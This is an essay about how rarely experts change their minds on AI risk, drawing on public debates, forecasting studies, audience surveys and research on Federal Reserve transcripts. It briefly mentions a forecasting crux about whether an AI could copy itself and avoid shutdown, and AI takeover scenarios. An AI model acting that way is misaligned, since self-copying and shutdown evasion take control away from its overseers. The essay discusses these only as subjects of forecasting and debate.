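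Three weeks later, Christiano said that the gain looked much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, that DeepMind had since published similar results, and that DeepMind appeared not to have cared much about this test. He said he would have moved towards Yudkowsky if only one of these had been true. Yudkowsky answered "you win a Bayes point", meaning that the outcome fit Christiano's view better, so that view deserved slightly more credence.

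Yudkowsky then limited his concession. He argued that if progress is mostly smooth but sometimes jumps, Christiano will win a small point in most weeks, and Yudkowsky will win back more once every year or two. The reasoning is sound, but it also allows a person to lose many small points without ever revising their main view. Yudkowsky also made a more damaging admission, that he had noticed this mistake only because Christiano was there to catch it, so he might be making others when Christiano was not. Christiano agreed that the episode was only a small update.

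This concession had several advantages that most lack. The claim was narrow, new facts came in within weeks, and a third person, Karnofsky, asked outright whether the claim still stood. If he hadn't asked, the discussion might have moved on after the bold accusation and the rebuttal, with no concession recorded.

The clearest case of a debater crediting an opponent's argument is Ngo's. In the later log, Yudkowsky described the thinking needed to invent advanced nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom, and argued that an AI capable of it would also notice itself and the humans around it. Ngo found part of this fairly persuasive. He said thinking about nanotechnology made him more sympathetic to the idea of a sharp jump when general intelligence arrives. But it also made him expect the jump to come later, which would leave more time to do useful things with weaker AI. He was also unsure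 how much of the effect came from a vague feeling that intelligence is like magic.

On a related question, he had moved away from Yudkowsky's view after thinking about it more. He used to find it fairly compelling that, because humans had shot ahead of other animals, AI would shoot ahead too. After looking into the details, he attributed part of the human leap to a sudden growth of culture that would not recur in AI training. A person can concede ground on one argument and regain some on another, so their overall view may barely change.

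Even someone following a debate live could misjudge how much a participant had learned from it. Soares thought that Ngo had learned a couple of things about Yudkowsky's thinking from one stretch of their conversation, but Ngo replied that he wasn't sure he had learned very much.

### The main question

None of these concessions includes a new probability of catastrophe. When Ngo asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that a "miracle", his term for a favourable surprise, would save humanity, Yudkowsky said that he did not find numbers especially helpful there and suspected he would not publish one if he had it. Ngo then asked whether the probability was more or less than 10%, and Yudkowsky answered that it was less.

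Readers therefore have an upper limit and nothing else. An increase from 4% to 8% during the debate would not have changed his answer.

Moments later Ngo said he was significantly less confident about how much he and Yudkowsky disagreed, at least about how AI systems would think. He said this after they cleared up a misunderstanding about the word "miracle". Ngo had taken it to mean something with a negligible chance of happening, while Yudkowsky meant something unlikely that people should nonetheless prepare for. Clearing this up made the gap between them seem smaller. Neither had said anything to suggest that his own credence had changed, although Ngo's statement looks like the largest movement in the session.

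The logs also contain a good reason why neither man conceded more: they disagreed about what should persuade anybody. Ngo thought people easily overrate a theory that fits what they already know, and that successful predictions are the best protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that there were only two major cases of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that people have to reason from those as well as they can. He said he held his conclusions less firmly than he would a law of physics, and accused Ngo of wanting "some particular kind of public obeisance".

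If Yudkowsky was already as uncertain as he thought he should be, a display of doubt would have told readers nothing new, so that phrase need not mean that he could not bear to look humble. Ngo was not necessarily being stubborn either, since he had asked for evidence he thought necessary and had not received it. He later wrote that he did not find Yudkowsky's basic intuitions too implausible, but thought they were too weak to support so much. He thought it would be more productive to try to see the world from Yudkowsky's perspective and work out the conclusions afresh than to keep debating those intuitions.

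Christiano's views on timing have changed since 2021, when he said that an explosive transformation by 2025 would mean his prediction was wrong. According to Patel's introduction to their November 2026 interview, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Neither statement shows whether anything Yudkowsky wrote influenced him.

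### Debates with a vote

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, this time in front of an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky argued that those who led an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers and industrialists had of theirs. Hanson disagreed. He reported on his blog that the audience had favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and favoured Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson won by the usual scoring, which compares the votes before and after, because he lost seven votes while Yudkowsky lost 13.

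At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The audience supported the motion by 67% to 33% before the debate and by 64% to 36% after it. LeCun and Mitchell won because they had gained three percentage points.

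A swing that small could happen even if neither side argued better, because the side that starts ahead has more supporters to lose and fewer opponents to win over. If one in ten listeners on each side had switched for no particular reason, the motion would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, ending at 63.6%, almost exactly the result in Toronto.

This kind of scoring penalises concession. Suppose a speaker for the motion lowers her estimate of the risk from 20% to 12% and says so. She can still honestly support the motion, but if her admission leads three listeners in a hundred to switch sides, her side loses three points and the other gains three, which may be enough to lose her the debate. Her own change of mind does not add to her score, because the organisers count only the audience's votes.

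Conceding a weak point might not hurt a speaker, because it could make them look fair and win listeners over. But the speaker has to weigh that chance in front of people who are about to vote, and in a team debate, a concession gives their partner a reason to be annoyed.

Yes-or-no votes also hide any change of mind in the audience that does not flip a listener's vote, however large it is.

In a poll, readers of the September exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano moved towards Yudkowsky on average. Some were surprised, because they had found him angry or evasive. Others pointed out that he had supplied most of the arguments, while Christiano had mainly been trying to identify a bet. One reader added that people predictably move towards a case they have just read, because they fail to allow for replies they have not heard. An audience's shift can therefore depend heavily on who used the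 time to make a case, and a participant who instead asks questions or clarifies a disagreement may lose votes as a result.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil in 2026

Jane Street used a sponsor's notice in Patel's September 2026 episode to advertise an October panel on the same question, fifteen years after it hosted Hanson and Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo and Erdil were to be among the panelists. The two then met on Patel's podcast in November. Patel wrote in his introduction to the recording that he had expected a debate, but that they had agreed on a lot more than he expected.

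Part of the surprise came from how Patel had pictured their positions. In his opening question, he said that Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo replied that humans would probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals unless AI companies slowed down substantially, but that he did not think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years. A listener who had accepted Patel's description would have thought Kokotajlo was moderating his view in the first few minutes, when he was only restating it.

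The two men agreed that a proper plan is needed and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary. Erdil still thought it was too early to pause AI development. They also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and whether it means much that current ones mostly seem nice.

They disagreed mainly about a feedback loop in AI research, and this was the main reason their odds differed, at about 20% and more than 50%. Better AI systems might find ways to get much more out of the same computers and data, which would produce still better systems, until ten years of progress fitted into about six months. Erdil did not think the evidence justified much confidence in such a loop. Patel's summary gives each man's position once, with no estimate from before the conversation, so it does not show that either of them changed his view during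 it.

Erdil had changed his views earlier. In November 2023 he held a dialogue with Kokotajlo and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. About a year and a half later, on a podcast from the research group Epoch AI, he said that some of his predictions in that dialogue had been too conservative, and that AI had made more progress in mathematics than he expected. He was admitting an error in an old forecast and attributing his change of mind to events, outside any debate with Kokotajlo. At about the time of the podcast, his median date for AI to push American economic growth above 5% a year was still about 30 to 35 years away. By November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040. The milestones differ, but it would be odd to expect full automation well before rapid growth, so his timeline had probably shortened considerably.

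Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts had moved closer in years but not in ratio. Erdil recalled that in 2023 he expected to wait roughly ten times as long for advanced AI as Kokotajlo did. In November 2026 Kokotajlo expected superintelligence the following year, while Erdil expected full automation in about 14 years, so the ratio was at least as large as before. But both waits had become much shorter, and the gap between them had fallen from several decades to a little over one. For someone deciding whether society needs a plan soon, the difference had shrunk, and the two men could agree on that without either conceding that the other had been right about the timing.

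## Do views on AI risk change in private before they change in public?

An outsider needs numerical estimates from before and after a conversation like Erdil and Kokotajlo's to tell whether it changed anyone's mind, preferably given where the speaker has little to lose by changing them. The Forecasting Research Institute collected roughly this kind of data in April and May 2023, when it paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to argue with each other for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave the participants aliases and reported both groups' starting and final estimates in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal Risk Analysis published the work in 2025.

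### Eight weeks of argument

Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in a relevant field. In a tournament the year before, all 11 had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them as people who could present the case for concern clearly.

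Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with a member of the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes.

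| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean forecast at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean forecast at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. The change is less encouraging when measured in odds, because the median concerned participant put the odds of catastrophe at about 333 times the median sceptic's figure at the start and still about 208 times at the end.

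Most participants did change their forecasts, though. Five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered them (one more only corrected a typing error), so the sceptics' changes nearly cancelled out and mostly don't show in the median. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited outside events, specifically how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. One of them had halved an estimate of 60%. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that would not meet the strict definition of catastrophe, which lowers the estimate without making the future look much better. The sixth gave no reason.

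The effects of events and arguments are hard to separate here. Some of the sceptics had argued that people would probably manage to control the technology in time. A concerned participant who lowered her estimate of the risk when regulators began to act was therefore moving towards the sceptics' position, even if she attributed the change only to the news.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and its summary of the other group's arguments mostly matched that group's own. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper understanding may take longer than eight weeks to reach.

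### Who could see the forecasts?

The aliases protected participants from the public, but not from each other. Participants explained their forecasts on a shared platform, where members of both groups read and questioned the explanations. Moderators attended most of the video calls, and the institute recorded them. Most of the quotations Rosenberg and colleagues print come from the platform, and in one the writer announces a new estimate of 30%, so all the participants could probably see at least some of the numbers.

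This is much weaker protection than a secret ballot. A concerned participant whose estimate fell sharply could have kept that from newspaper readers, but her opponents and allies might well have noticed. If she worked in AI safety, she might also have worried that the foundation that had recommended her would hear of it. She may also have felt an obligation to her labelled team, since the students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment felt one to strangers after much less than eight weeks together.

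Even so, the result is evidence that reputation isn't the whole explanation. If people hold firm in debates mainly because thousands are watching, they should move much more without that audience. The institute had also made it easier to concede in other ways. Nobody voted on a winner, moderators stepped in when an exchange became combative, and participants were asked to work out what would change their minds. Yet the sceptics' median rose by only two hundredths of a percentage point. The simplest explanation is that most of them understood the other side's case and did not find it strong.

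Reputation could still explain part of why the forecasts moved so little. The institute had no comparison group that forecast under real names, so nobody knows whether named participants would have moved even less. The sceptics had also filed low forecasts a year earlier, and if committing to a view strengthens the belief itself, using an alias later would not undo that. Few of the participants probably had as much at stake as Pinker or Yudkowsky, whose names are attached to decades of argument. The small change in forecasts is therefore better evidence that the arguments failed to persuade participants than it is of what famous people would say in confidence.

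### What would have changed their minds?

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the staff turned the best into questions that would be resolved by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the method with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. She thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 25%, because a consistent forecaster's possible future estimates must average out to her present one.

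This rule severely limits how often a sceptic can expect to change her mind. If she puts the risk at 0.1%, she can expect at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or more, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Even an open-minded person in her position will usually leave a debate with a very low estimate, whether or not anyone is watching.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair of opponents. Sceptics generally did not trust long chains of theoretical reasoning, but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned group gave theory more weight and cared more about progress in making AI systems safe,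 so evidence that would change one group's views would often not change the other's.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that another crux, whether a participant's own peers would change their views on AI risk by 2030, was highly informative for both groups. Participants may expect to fall in line with their peers, which would be normative influence, but the institute thinks informational influence is more likely. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something you should know about.

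On the second reading, people who keep a change of mind private can also keep others from changing theirs. Suppose ten researchers each have a small doubt, and each would revise their estimates considerably if they knew the other nine had doubts too. If all ten keep quiet, each sees nine apparently confident colleagues and treats their confidence as evidence. Their estimates would then stay the same even though nobody feels pressure to conform.

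### How have forecasts fared since?

AI has progressed faster than many forecasters expected. In the 2022 tournament from which the institute recruited its sceptics, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI did this in 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months or so. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He counts himself among those who underestimated it. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for the industry's hype.

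Forecasters got some things right, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one clear failure in a set of forecasts about AI test scores. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents ignored the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep high scores quiet because they might attract scrutiny, a mistake more about what companies disclose than about what AI can do.

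People in the concerned camp have erred in the other direction. In AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues predicted faster progress than the first year brought. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

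A sceptic whose forecast of when AI would win the mathematics medal was ten years out has good reason to trust her other forecasts of timing less, but not necessarily to raise her estimate of extinction. The participants in the 2023 project had said in advance that progress in many AI abilities was not a strong crux for them. Several sceptics relied mainly on how hard it would be to kill everyone, and a medal in mathematics is little evidence about that. If their estimates of catastrophe have hardly changed since, that is consistent with what they said in advance.

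### A Harvard audience, before and after

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured the credences of people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard one evening in March 2026 about his and Yudkowsky's book. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions anonymously before and after the event.

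Audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. A third of the audience moved up, 7% moved down, and 61% gave the same answer both times. The results varied greatly with how much people had already heard about the subject.

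| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The groups started from similar estimates, so the well-informed were not already closer to the top of the scale. The most likely explanation is that they had already heard most of what Soares said and taken it into account. People who have thought about a question for years may also be more committed to their answers, and this survey can't separate the two explanations. Only two self-described experts changed their answers, which is too few to establish that experts became less worried.

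This study looked at an audience rather than a meeting between the camps. The participants had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, given by one of the two researchers. Some may have felt pressure to give a higher number after hearing him, though Kestin and Soares point out that anonymity should have reduced this. The study had no comparison group that heard a sceptic.

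How often people seem to change their minds depends partly on how precisely they are asked to answer. At Harvard, listeners chose from wide ranges, which hid small updates. A listener who went from 41% to 59% would have ticked the same box twice, although that change takes evidence about twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Only 35 of 89 changed their answers. In the 2023 project, participants could give exact figures, and at least 15 of the 22 changed theirs.

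### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

The best-known reversals on AI risk came from two scientists who had helped invent the technology. Both described the change in public within months, so readers can search their accounts for signs that they hid earlier doubts.

Geoffrey Hinton was still at Google in late March 2023 when he told CBS News that he had until quite recently expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. Asked about AI wiping out humanity, he said only that it was not inconceivable. On 1 May The New York Times reported that he had left Google. He told the paper that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and no longer thought so. He said he had not signed that spring's open letters about AI because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit.

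Hinton did hold something back, but by his account only for weeks, and he had already revealed his change of view about timing while Google employed him. He attributed his change of mind partly to the performance of the newest language models and partly to the idea that copies of a digital network can share what each has learned almost instantly, which brains cannot do. That ability persuaded him that digital intelligence might be better than the biological kind.

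Geoffrey Hinton's worry that advanced AI could go badly was public by 2015. That year, Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom reported a conversation in which Hinton said he did not expect AI to reach human level before 2070. Hinton also said that political systems would use it to terrorise people, and that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he carried on with the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. In 2023 he brought the date forward and began to treat the danger as his own concern.

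In 2024 he said that his own impression of the existential risk was above 50%, but that he usually gave 10% to 20% because people he respected thought it was lower. This is an example of informational influence, and it shows how private and public estimates can differ without any dishonesty. Someone who heard only the lower figure would not have known how worried his own reasoning made him.

In blog essays from the summer of 2023, Yoshua Bengio wrote that ChatGPT had prompted him to revise his estimate of when AI would reach human level, from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He had known the arguments about catastrophe for years without taking them much to heart, and he tried to explain why. He wrote that it is painful for a researcher to consider that his life's work might be greatly destructive, and that human nature leads people to brush such thoughts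 aside or look for comforting arguments.

Bengio describes avoiding alarm rather than hiding it. If he is right, he would have expressed the same calm view in an anonymous questionnaire in 2020 as he did in public, and his attachment to his work, rather than concern about his audience, kept him from changing his mind. But the evidence had also changed by 2023, and someone who had weighed the arguments dispassionately all along might have changed their mind at the same time, so Bengio's explanation fits his experience but doesn't prove that his feelings caused the delay.

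### The announcements of November 2026

METR published a report in early November 2026 that set off a second cluster of reversals. Its researchers estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, including Kokotajlo, responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of them now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected such AI soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

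Lifland and colleagues also disclosed that their model had performed badly. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now inferred from METR's report. They listed possible reasons for the failure and called the report the biggest single cause of their change of mind.

The AI 2027 forecasters publish forecasts every few months, so they could not have hidden a change for long without misreporting their own views. Their earlier record suggests they are also willing to report changes that reflect less well on them. According to FutureSearch, a rival forecasting group, three of them pushed back their dates for superhuman AI programmers during 2025, towards FutureSearch's more cautious position. For months they told readers that the year in the title of their best-known work was probably too early. Two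 of them then shortened their timelines in early 2026.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2023 dialogue with Erdil and Kokotajlo and now works at METR, corrected herself almost as quickly. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five. That estimate was very uncertain, but ten months before her prediction came due, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts were much too conservative.

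In his November essay, Patel recalls a question he had asked Dario Amodei two years earlier, before his views changed. He wanted to know why language models, which know so much about so many fields, did not connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries. When AI systems began to do this in mathematics, Patel had an answer to a question he had asked in public. Similarly, Aaronson got an answer when AI agents passed the tests he and his colleagues used to mention.

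He had debated the question in private as well as on his podcast, so listeners can't tell whether a particular hesitation came from a guest or a friend. Three people also worked with him on much of the research and writing. His example suggests that a change of mind can happen largely outside the podcast transcripts, though he announced his soon afterwards.

One sceptical listener asked Patel whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day. Patel replied that current models are worse than people at almost everything, as he had long argued. He had since added that AI research, like mathematics, offers many ways to check whether an idea works. AI could therefore become very good at AI research while remaining poor at most jobs, and then improve itself at those jobs too.

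The admission in the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, dates from the same month. The Defense One article is about experts who had come to think superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was unimpressed by how suddenly people had changed their views. Many seemed to him to be making up for an earlier failure to update. He asked whether they had really needed three people from METR before they would believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress, and thought they should have changed their minds months earlier.

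He may be right about some of them. People who had been uneasy since the summer could have waited for a respectable occasion to say so, such as METR's report or seeing others go first. But there is also an honest reason to wait for an outside check, since AI companies profit when investors think progress is fast. Many people would be expected to update in the same week if the same new evidence reached them all. Telling these explanations apart would require their confidential estimates from September and October.

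The clearest sign of a private doubt that came before a public one points the other way. Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. On 22 November, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he reported that he had since become "less and less comfortable" with that position. He argued that METR had measured how much AI speeds up AI research, and that its findings were no evidence that such research would soon produce systems better than experts at everything. He had evidently held the doubt before he published it, but for no more than about two and a half weeks, and he published it when the people around him were moving the opposite way.

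### Sooner, or more dangerous?

Almost all of these announcements are about when powerful AI will arrive, with far less about how likely it is to end in catastrophe.

A forecast of harm from AI by a given date depends partly on how fast the forecaster expects AI to advance. In the 2023 project, much of the disagreement between concerned participants and sceptics about this century was about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. But their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including outcomes short of extinction, were 40% and 30%.

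Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe if AI displaces humans, but only a 2% chance of displacement by 2100. Her estimate of the risk this century is then 0.6%. If new results persuade her that the chance of displacement by 2100 is 50%, her estimate rises to 15%. She would seem to have joined those who are concerned about AI risk, even though her opinion of how dangerous AI is had not changed.

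For someone who already expected superintelligence within 15 years, an earlier date has no such effect and matters only if it leaves less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues reason this way when they call for a pause. They say companies are not on track to make an automated AI researcher safe, and that using an unsafe one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They made this argument in the same post as their new dates, but they already held this view and gave no new probability of catastrophe with it.

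Hinton and Bengio became more worried and said so plainly. Neither had published a probability of catastrophe beforehand, so the size of the change is unknown. People visibly update their views on AI timelines partly because they give numerical forecasts, which can be checked repeatedly against events.

### Scientists who doubt their own findings

Psychologists have tried to count private changes of mind in their own field. In the Loss-of-Confidence Project, Julia Rohrer and colleagues invited researchers to state publicly that they no longer trusted one of their own published findings because of a flaw in theory or method for which they took responsibility. The team published 13 such statements in 2021.

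The team also ran an anonymous survey of 316 scientists from various fields. About 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings. Fewer than one in five of those said their loss of confidence was on the public record.

This is direct evidence that experts often change their minds without telling the public. Many respondents thought a statement was unnecessary because few people had paid attention to the finding, so "hiding" is too strong a word for much of this silence. Others did not know how or where to make a statement, did not want to hurt their co-authors, or worried about how people would see them. The volunteers who answered may have been unusually interested in scientific error, which would make the 44% too high for scientists in general.

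The proportions can't be applied to AI risk. A well-known commentator can't justify keeping a change of mind private by saying that nobody noticed her original opinion, and she can publish a correction in an afternoon without asking a co-author or a journal. That should make undisclosed doubts rarer. But a scientist who disowns one paper still has her others, while a commentator known for a single view of AI would be giving up the basis of her reputation. Researchers could settle which effect is larger by anonymously asking commentators whether their estimate of the chance of catastrophe has changed substantially in the past five years, and whether they have said so in public.

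### Remembering an old opinion

Such a survey would still depend on people's memories of what they used to think, and people tend to remember their old views as closer to their current ones than they were. In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman published an experiment on high-school students' opinions about busing, the policy of sending children to more distant schools to reduce racial segregation. In a group discussion, a well-prepared student working for the researchers persuaded the others to change their views. When the students were later asked to recall their original opinions, they gave answers close to their new ones, even though the researchers had reminded them that the original answers were on file.

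An expert persuaded in this way could sincerely deny that she had changed her mind. Her failure to concede wouldn't have to come from concern about an audience, since she wouldn't remember having held a different view. This might explain some of the people Aaronson complains about, who say after each advance in AI that nobody ever doubted it.

Memory can also exaggerate a change. Michael Conway and Michael Ross reported in 1984 that students who had taken a study-skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while students still on the waiting list did not. The course had not improved their grades, but they had expected it to help. Someone who describes how they came to worry about AI risk may likewise overstate how complacent they used to be, particularly if listeners enjoy the contrast.

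People's explanations of why they changed their minds are even less reliable. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements and offer plausible guesses instead. The three concerned forecasters who credited governments for their lower estimates may have been right, but it is equally possible that weeks of talking to sceptics had made them less worried and they then noticed a headline that seemed to justify a lower number.

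Hinton's memory of his old timeline can be checked against a statement from 2015, when he gave a date of no earlier than 2070. In 2023 he told The New York Times that his timeline had been 30 to 50 years or longer, which is consistent with the earlier date, then 47 years away. No comparable figure from before 2023 exists for how dangerous he thought AI was. The only evidence on that question is his recollection and a few gloomy remarks he made to Bostrom.

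## Does privacy or a different format make it easier to concede?

People misremember their old opinions, so a transcript of a discussion would be good evidence of private changes of mind if the participants thought nobody was keeping one. The US Federal Reserve accidentally produced almost two decades of such transcripts.

### A committee that found it had been on the record

The Federal Open Market Committee, made up of seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks, sets US interest rates. From the mid-1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. Staff did record over them, but only after typing up nearly every word and filing a copy. Most members learned of these files in October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the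 old transcripts after a five-year delay, and from then on members expected everything they said to be published in the same way.

Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had argued against publication. He told a House committee that many participants' views change during a meeting as evidence emerges, and that without privacy the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He was defending his own institution's secrecy, but researchers could test his prediction because transcripts survive from both periods.

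In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used transcripts of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee to show that members became less likely to voice dissent from the chairman once they expected the transcripts to be published. Speech is a better measure of disagreement than votes here, because the committee votes almost unanimously. In a 2005 article on the Greenspan years, Meade had found disagreement about the short-term interest rate around 30% of the time in discussion, but formal dissent in only 7.5% of votes.

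The economy and the committee's membership also changed over those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) therefore compares newcomers with veterans. Outsiders know little about a newcomer's ability, so a published remark can affect her reputation more. Suppose newcomers' interjections fell from ten per meeting to six, while veterans' fell from ten to nine. Other changes in 1993 presumably affected both groups alike, so the extra drop of three would be the effect of newcomers' greater concern for their careers.

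The economists applied this method to 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006, using an algorithm that sorts text by topic. They analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members present their views on the economy after weeks of preparation. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal for interest rates.

After 1993, newcomers used more figures and covered a wider range of topics in the first part of meetings than before, relative to veterans. Hansen and colleagues call this discipline, meaning that people prepare more when they expect an audience. In the second part, newcomers interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which is consistent with conformity. Overall, meetings became more scripted and less interactive.

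The economists weighed the two effects by measuring how far each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues went on to discuss. Newcomers gained influence after 1993, particularly over Greenspan, and the economists conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. This conclusion is the less secure part of their result, since a member can change what a committee talks about without improving its decisions. The loss of back-and-forth is also the more important finding for anyone hoping to hear concessions, because a member who reads out a well-researched statement has little opportunity to say that a colleague has just persuaded her.

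Publicity may reduce conformity as well as increase it. In the theories that Hansen and colleagues review, experts who are unsure of their ability agree with the group because it is safer, while those who know their ability may exaggerate their differences from the group to look confident. An audience might therefore make a young AI researcher more cautious and a famous one more extreme.

Keeping a record can also lead people to have the real argument elsewhere. Greenspan used to visit the other governors individually in the week before a meeting to tell them which way he was leaning. Such talks were easier in Washington than with the regional presidents. But Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they looked only at the presidents, so private talks probably don't explain the results. Two people who plan to debate AI risk can also talk on the phone first. If one of them concedes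 a point during the call, the recording will start from her new position.

### How much does a delay help?

The committee's behaviour changed even though outsiders would not be able to read what members said for five years. Delayed publication therefore does not give speakers the freedom of a private conversation. Members apparently cared what people would think of them years later, or knew they would still have careers by then.

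A delay still has some advantages for a debate about AI. It keeps a concession out of the week's headlines, and by the time the transcript appears, events may have made the concession look wise. But nobody can correct a bad argument in the transcript while it is influencing decisions. Five years is also an especially long wait in this dispute. If superintelligence arrives within a year, as Christiano told Patel it might, a transcript sealed in 2026 could easily appear too late to be useful. If it does not, the sceptics would have to wait until 2031 to quote any failed warnings in the transcript.

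The best-known argument for a much longer delay comes from the 1787 Philadelphia convention that wrote the US Constitution. The delegates met behind closed doors and agreed not to repeat what anyone said. Writers on deliberation often quote James Madison's explanation that if members had committed themselves publicly at first, they would have felt they had to keep their positions to be consistent. In the closed sessions, he said, nobody felt obliged to keep an opinion he no longer thought was true.

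Those words come from the journal of the historian Jared Sparks, who visited Madison in April 1830. They are Sparks's summary of what Madison, then aged 79, remembered about events 43 years earlier. Madison also had an interest in defending the Convention. But the idea also appears in his notes for 28 May 1787, which report a debate on whether any member could demand a record of how each individual voted. Rufus King objected that opinions would change often and fill the minutes with contradictions. George Mason added that such a record would make it harder for members to change their minds "on conviction", and would give the Convention's opponents material to use against it. The delegates rejected the rule unanimously. Madison revised his notes in later years, which slightly weakens them as evidence, but they are far closer to the event than Sparks's journal.

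These records show that the delegates expected secrecy to help people change their minds, but they cannot show that it did, because there was no public convention to compare it with. Secrecy also did not guarantee agreement, since Mason himself refused to sign the finished document.

Thomas Jefferson, then in Paris, called the secrecy rule an "abominable" precedent. The delegates also used their privacy to bargain over slavery, and agreed that Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808. A willingness to yield is valuable only if people yield to good arguments, and outsiders could not examine the delegates' arguments until Madison's notes appeared in 1840.

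### Secret votes

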